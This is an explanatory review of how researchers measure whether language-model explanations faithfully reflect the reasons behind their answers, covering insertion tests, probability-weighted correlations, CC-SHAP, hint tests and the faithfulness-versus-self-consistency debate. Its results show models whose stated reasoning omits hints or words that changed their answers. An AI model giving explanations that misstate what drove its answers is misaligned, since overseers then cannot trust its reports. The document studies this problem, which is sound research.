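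To find such words, the researchers trained an editor, another T5 model, to fill in missing words so that the pair fits a given label. For each test pair, the editor generated four insertions at each of four positions. As a baseline, they also inserted random adjectives and adverbs. The table combines results from both methods for the four T5 designs that Hase and colleagues had studied.

| Design | Pairs where an insertion changed the label | Share of those with the insertion unmentioned | Unmentioned, as a share of all pairs |
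|---|---|---|---|
| One model, explanation written without the label (MT-RE) | 65.0% | 53.3% | 34.6% |
| One model, explanation written for the label (MT-RA) | 63.8% | 48.6% | 31.1% |
| Two models, explanation written without the label (ST-RE) | 61.2% | 58.3% | 35.6% |
| Two models, an explanation for every label (ST-RA) | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |

The two-model designs did no better than the others at producing faithful explanations on e-SNLI, even though their labels can depend on the explanation. Atanasova and colleagues found no consistent ranking of the designs across their three datasets.

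The last column counts a pair if the search finds even one insertion that the explanation doesn't mention, so more attempts would raise the figure. It therefore doesn't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful. The test also covers only the altered pairs and only the reasons for a changed label. The results also depend on the type of word inserted, since the explanations left out random words more often than the editor's insertions, perhaps because the random words were rare in the training data.

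Checking whether the explanation mentions the inserted word is also a crude test. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion could make the model focus on another part of the input, and that an explanation can be faithful to one reason while omitting another. They argue that the explanation should still point to the insertion because it changed the label, and they expect other causes to be rare. They also checked the first 100 test items for each model by hand for explanations that used a synonym of the inserted word, and found none.

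*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) raises a more serious objection. A model that copies its whole input as the explanation would get a perfect score, because it would mention every inserted word, without showing which words mattered. The test also counts an insertion only if it changes the most probable label, so raising a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count, while raising it from 1% to 49% does not.

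### Measuring how much each word matters

Siegel and colleagues propose a correlation instead. They measure the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance between the label probabilities before it (P) and after it (Q):

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(label) − Q(label)|

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is that three people are riding in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the premise lowered the probability of neutral from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised the probability of contradiction from 23.6% to 94.4%, while entailment stayed at 0.1%. The distance between the two predictions is ½(0.701 + 0.708), or about 0.70. The new explanation, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", mentions the inserted word.

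The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It is positive if explanations tend to mention words that had a large effect and omit those that had little. Copying the input no longer raises the score, because the copy mentions every inserted word regardless of its effect.

They tested Llama 2 models, with 20 worked examples in each prompt. The table shows the results on e-SNLI.

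| Model | Order | Label accuracy | Label-changing insertions left unmentioned | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Label first | 57.7% | 32.5% | 0.245 |
| 7B | Explanation first | 47.6% | 43.5% | 0.141 |
| 13B | Label first | 67.1% | 39.4% | 0.227 |
| 13B | Explanation first | 55.5% | 45.5% | 0.189 |
| 70B | Label first | 85.5% | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| 70B | Explanation first | 74.9% | 37.2% | 0.304 |

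The largest model scored best on both measures. All the correlations are above 0, so a mention of a word is some evidence that the word mattered. But even with a correlation of 0.411, the effect of an insertion accounts for only about 17% of the variation in mentions.

At every size, explanations written after the label had a higher correlation than those written before it. This is surprising if one expects an explanation to be more faithful when it can influence the label. The result was reversed on ComVE, where the task is to identify which of two sentences makes no sense, so neither order is generally better.

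The two measures differ most on long explanations. On ECQA's commonsense questions, the 70B model left 24.1% of the label-changing insertions unmentioned when it gave the answer first, a smaller share than on e-SNLI, but the correlation was only 0.083. Its ECQA explanations go through all five answer options and repeat much of the question each time, so they mention most inserted words whether or not they matter. Counting omissions would therefore make a long explanation look more faithful than a short one just because it is longer.

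The correlation still depends only on which words an explanation mentions. An explanation that mentions "joyous" in a nonsensical argument counts the same as one that explains why joyous horses are probably not scrawny.

### Testing the stated reason

Other tests check whether the model's answers agree with the claim in its explanation. Atanasova and colleagues did this using e-SNLI's sentence patterns. In one pair, the hypothesis is that some people are having a chat before they go into their work building. The model chose neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned the two halves of the explanation into a new premise, "People are talking", and a new hypothesis, "They are having a chat." If the explanation is faithful, the model should choose neutral again, but it chose entailment.

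They could build such a pair for 39% to 45% of the test items, depending on the design. The label changed for 7.7% to 9.7% of all items, or 17% to 24% of the pairs. In the other pairs, the model gave its own stated reason the same label it had given the original item. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new pair may contain the same cue as the old one.

*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) describes a faithfulness test that changes only the hypothesis. If a model explains an entailment with "The dog is an animal", replacing "dog" with "animal" in the hypothesis should leave the label as entailment. If it explains a contradiction with "A is not B", replacing one term with the other in the hypothesis should change the label to entailment. The researchers ran their main tests on e-SNLI-VE, where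 the premise is a photograph, so that the model could not match the new words with words in the premise.

The method assumes that the stated reason fully accounts for the label. Explanations of neutral labels often violate this assumption because e-SNLI's rules require only one good reason. For the swing pair, "Woman does not imply mother" leads to the new hypothesis "A young woman is playing with her daughter in a swing", and the test counts only entailment as correct. But the caption still doesn't establish that the child is a daughter or that the woman is playing with her. A model that correctly chose neutral again would fail the test, even though its explanation was only incomplete.

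Researchers can ask large language models about a wider range of new cases. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use a criterion they call counterfactual simulatability, under which someone who reads an explanation should be able to predict the model's answers to related questions. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it is not hard to find.

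In this method, a language model writes new questions that the explanation should help to answer. People then infer from the explanation how the model that gave it would answer, skipping any question the explanation doesn't settle. The score, called precision, is the share of inferences that match the model's actual answers. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both far behind today's models, precision was about 80% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. Reasoning written before the answer was not much more precise than explanations written afterwards.

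As a check, Chen and colleagues made a model explain the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score does detect bad explanations. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, and they warn that training models to give explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise. They used general-knowledge questions and human preference data, so the figures may not hold for e-SNLI. A low score is also ambiguous in the same way as a contradiction, because GPT-4 may have used the fact about pork in its first answer and failed to apply it in the second.

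### CC-SHAP and later results on e-SNLI

Parcalabescu and Frank developed a measure, CC-SHAP, that compares what the answer depends on with what the explanation depends on. It uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the input words. A word's value is the weighted average of how much the output's probability changes when the word is added to each possible subset of the other words.

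Here is an invented example with only two words from the swing hypothesis and caption. Suppose the model gives neutral a probability of 0.33 with both words hidden, 0.35 with only "woman" visible, 0.60 with only "mother" visible and 0.90 with both. Then

- φ(woman) = ½[(0.35 − 0.33) + (0.90 − 0.60)] = 0.16
- φ(mother) = ½[(0.60 − 0.33) + (0.90 − 0.35)] = 0.41

The values add up to 0.57, the full rise from 0.33 to 0.90, and "mother" accounts for 72% of it. CC-SHAP calculates such shares for the answer and for the words of the explanation, then compares them. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a score near 1 means that the same input words influence both. If the explanation relied equally on "woman" and "mother", the two sets of shares would differ and the score would fall. With many input words there are too many subsets to try them all, so the program samples them.

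In their 2026 study of quantization, Wang and colleagues used CC-SHAP and a test by Turpin and colleagues that adds a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer. An explanation fails the hint test if the hint changes the answer and the explanation doesn't reveal this. The explanations in the study are step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The table gives some of the e-SNLI results.

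| Model | Version | Passed the hint test | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full precision | 90.2% | 0.843 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Full precision | 95.6% | 0.876 |
| Llama3-8B | Full precision | 52.6% | 0.742 |
| Llama3-70B | Full precision | 87.0% | 0.741 |
| Llama3-70B | 4-bit, bitsandbytes | 83.4% | 0.278 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Full precision | 90.0% | 0.819 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4-bit, GPTQ | 41.8% | 0.895 |

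Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to give more faithful explanations, in line with what Siegel and colleagues found in 2025. For Llama3, however, only the hint test supports this. The 70B model passed it far more often than the 8B model, but their CC-SHAP scores were the same. The higher pass rate may also have little to do with the explanations, because a model that never follows the hint passes every time, whatever it writes.

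Quantization reduced faithfulness moderately on average, by 3.4% on the hint test and 0.05 on CC-SHAP across the three datasets, but some models changed much more. GPTQ compression cut Qwen2.5-14B's pass rate on the hint test by more than half while its CC-SHAP score rose, and a 4-bit version of Llama3-70B showed the opposite pattern. Someone who ran only one of the tests would have concluded that one of these models was as faithful as before.

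Dhaini and colleagues compared two other measures on e-SNLI and five more datasets. One averages three checks, including whether the model detects that important words are missing from the input. The other tests whether the model switches to a different answer when given the original question and an explanation edited to support that answer. If it switches, the original explanation counts as faithful. The two measures disagreed on roughly half of the explanations.

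Part of this disagreement comes from the cut-off, because the researchers counted only the top quarter of scores on the averaged measure as faithful. If a share p of the explanations passed the editing test and the two measures were unrelated, the measures would disagree on 0.25 + 0.5p of the explanations, which is half when p is 0.5. If three quarters passed, the measures would disagree on at least half even if they ranked the explanations in the same order. The 50% figure alone therefore can't show how differently the measures work.

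A model that adopts whatever answer the prompt suggests will pass the editing test, because it will follow the edited explanation. It will also follow a hint, and will therefore fail the hint test unless its explanation mentions the hint.

Tests that damage a model's step-by-step reasoning have a similar problem. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning, cut it short or replaced it with dots, assuming that the answer should change if the model relies on its reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may be able to answer from the question alone, in which case ignoring a mistake is sensible. Models can probably answer this way on e-SNLI, where step-by-step reasoning did not improve the accuracy of the ones Dhaini and colleagues tested.

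### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. A faithful explanation describes the process inside the model, but the tests mostly compare outputs. A model could use different parameters to produce its answers and its explanations, and the two could still agree. They therefore call the tests measures of self-consistency. They ran several of the tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and different tests gave different results for the same models and data. CC-SHAP agreed most with the insertion test. The comparison was inconclusive about whether model size is linked to consistency.

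Siegel and colleagues reply that changing the input reveals something about the model's reasoning. If inserting "joyous" changes the label probabilities, the label depends on that word in that context, and one can check whether the explanation reflects this. They add that examining a model's internals is not guaranteed to reveal its reasoning either. One method used internal activations to detect when a model gives an answer it "knows" is false, but later work found that the method often picks up features unrelated to knowledge.

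Much of the dispute is about how detailed an account of the model's reasoning has to be. Insertions and Shapley values can show which words the label depends on, but not what the model does with them. If a classifier ignores the caption and picks neutral because of "mother", words in the caption would get no credit for the label. If its explanations depend on "woman" and "child" in the caption, CC-SHAP would show the mismatch, which would be evidence of unfaithfulness. But CC-SHAP could also be close to 1 for a classifier that uses all four words without comparing them as the explanation describes.

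Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency necessary for faithfulness, which would mean that every failed consistency test proves an explanation unfaithful. This claim is too strong for tests that compare a model's answers to different inputs. If a model detects a dog when processing one question but misses it when processing another, it contradicts itself, but both of its explanations may be faithful.
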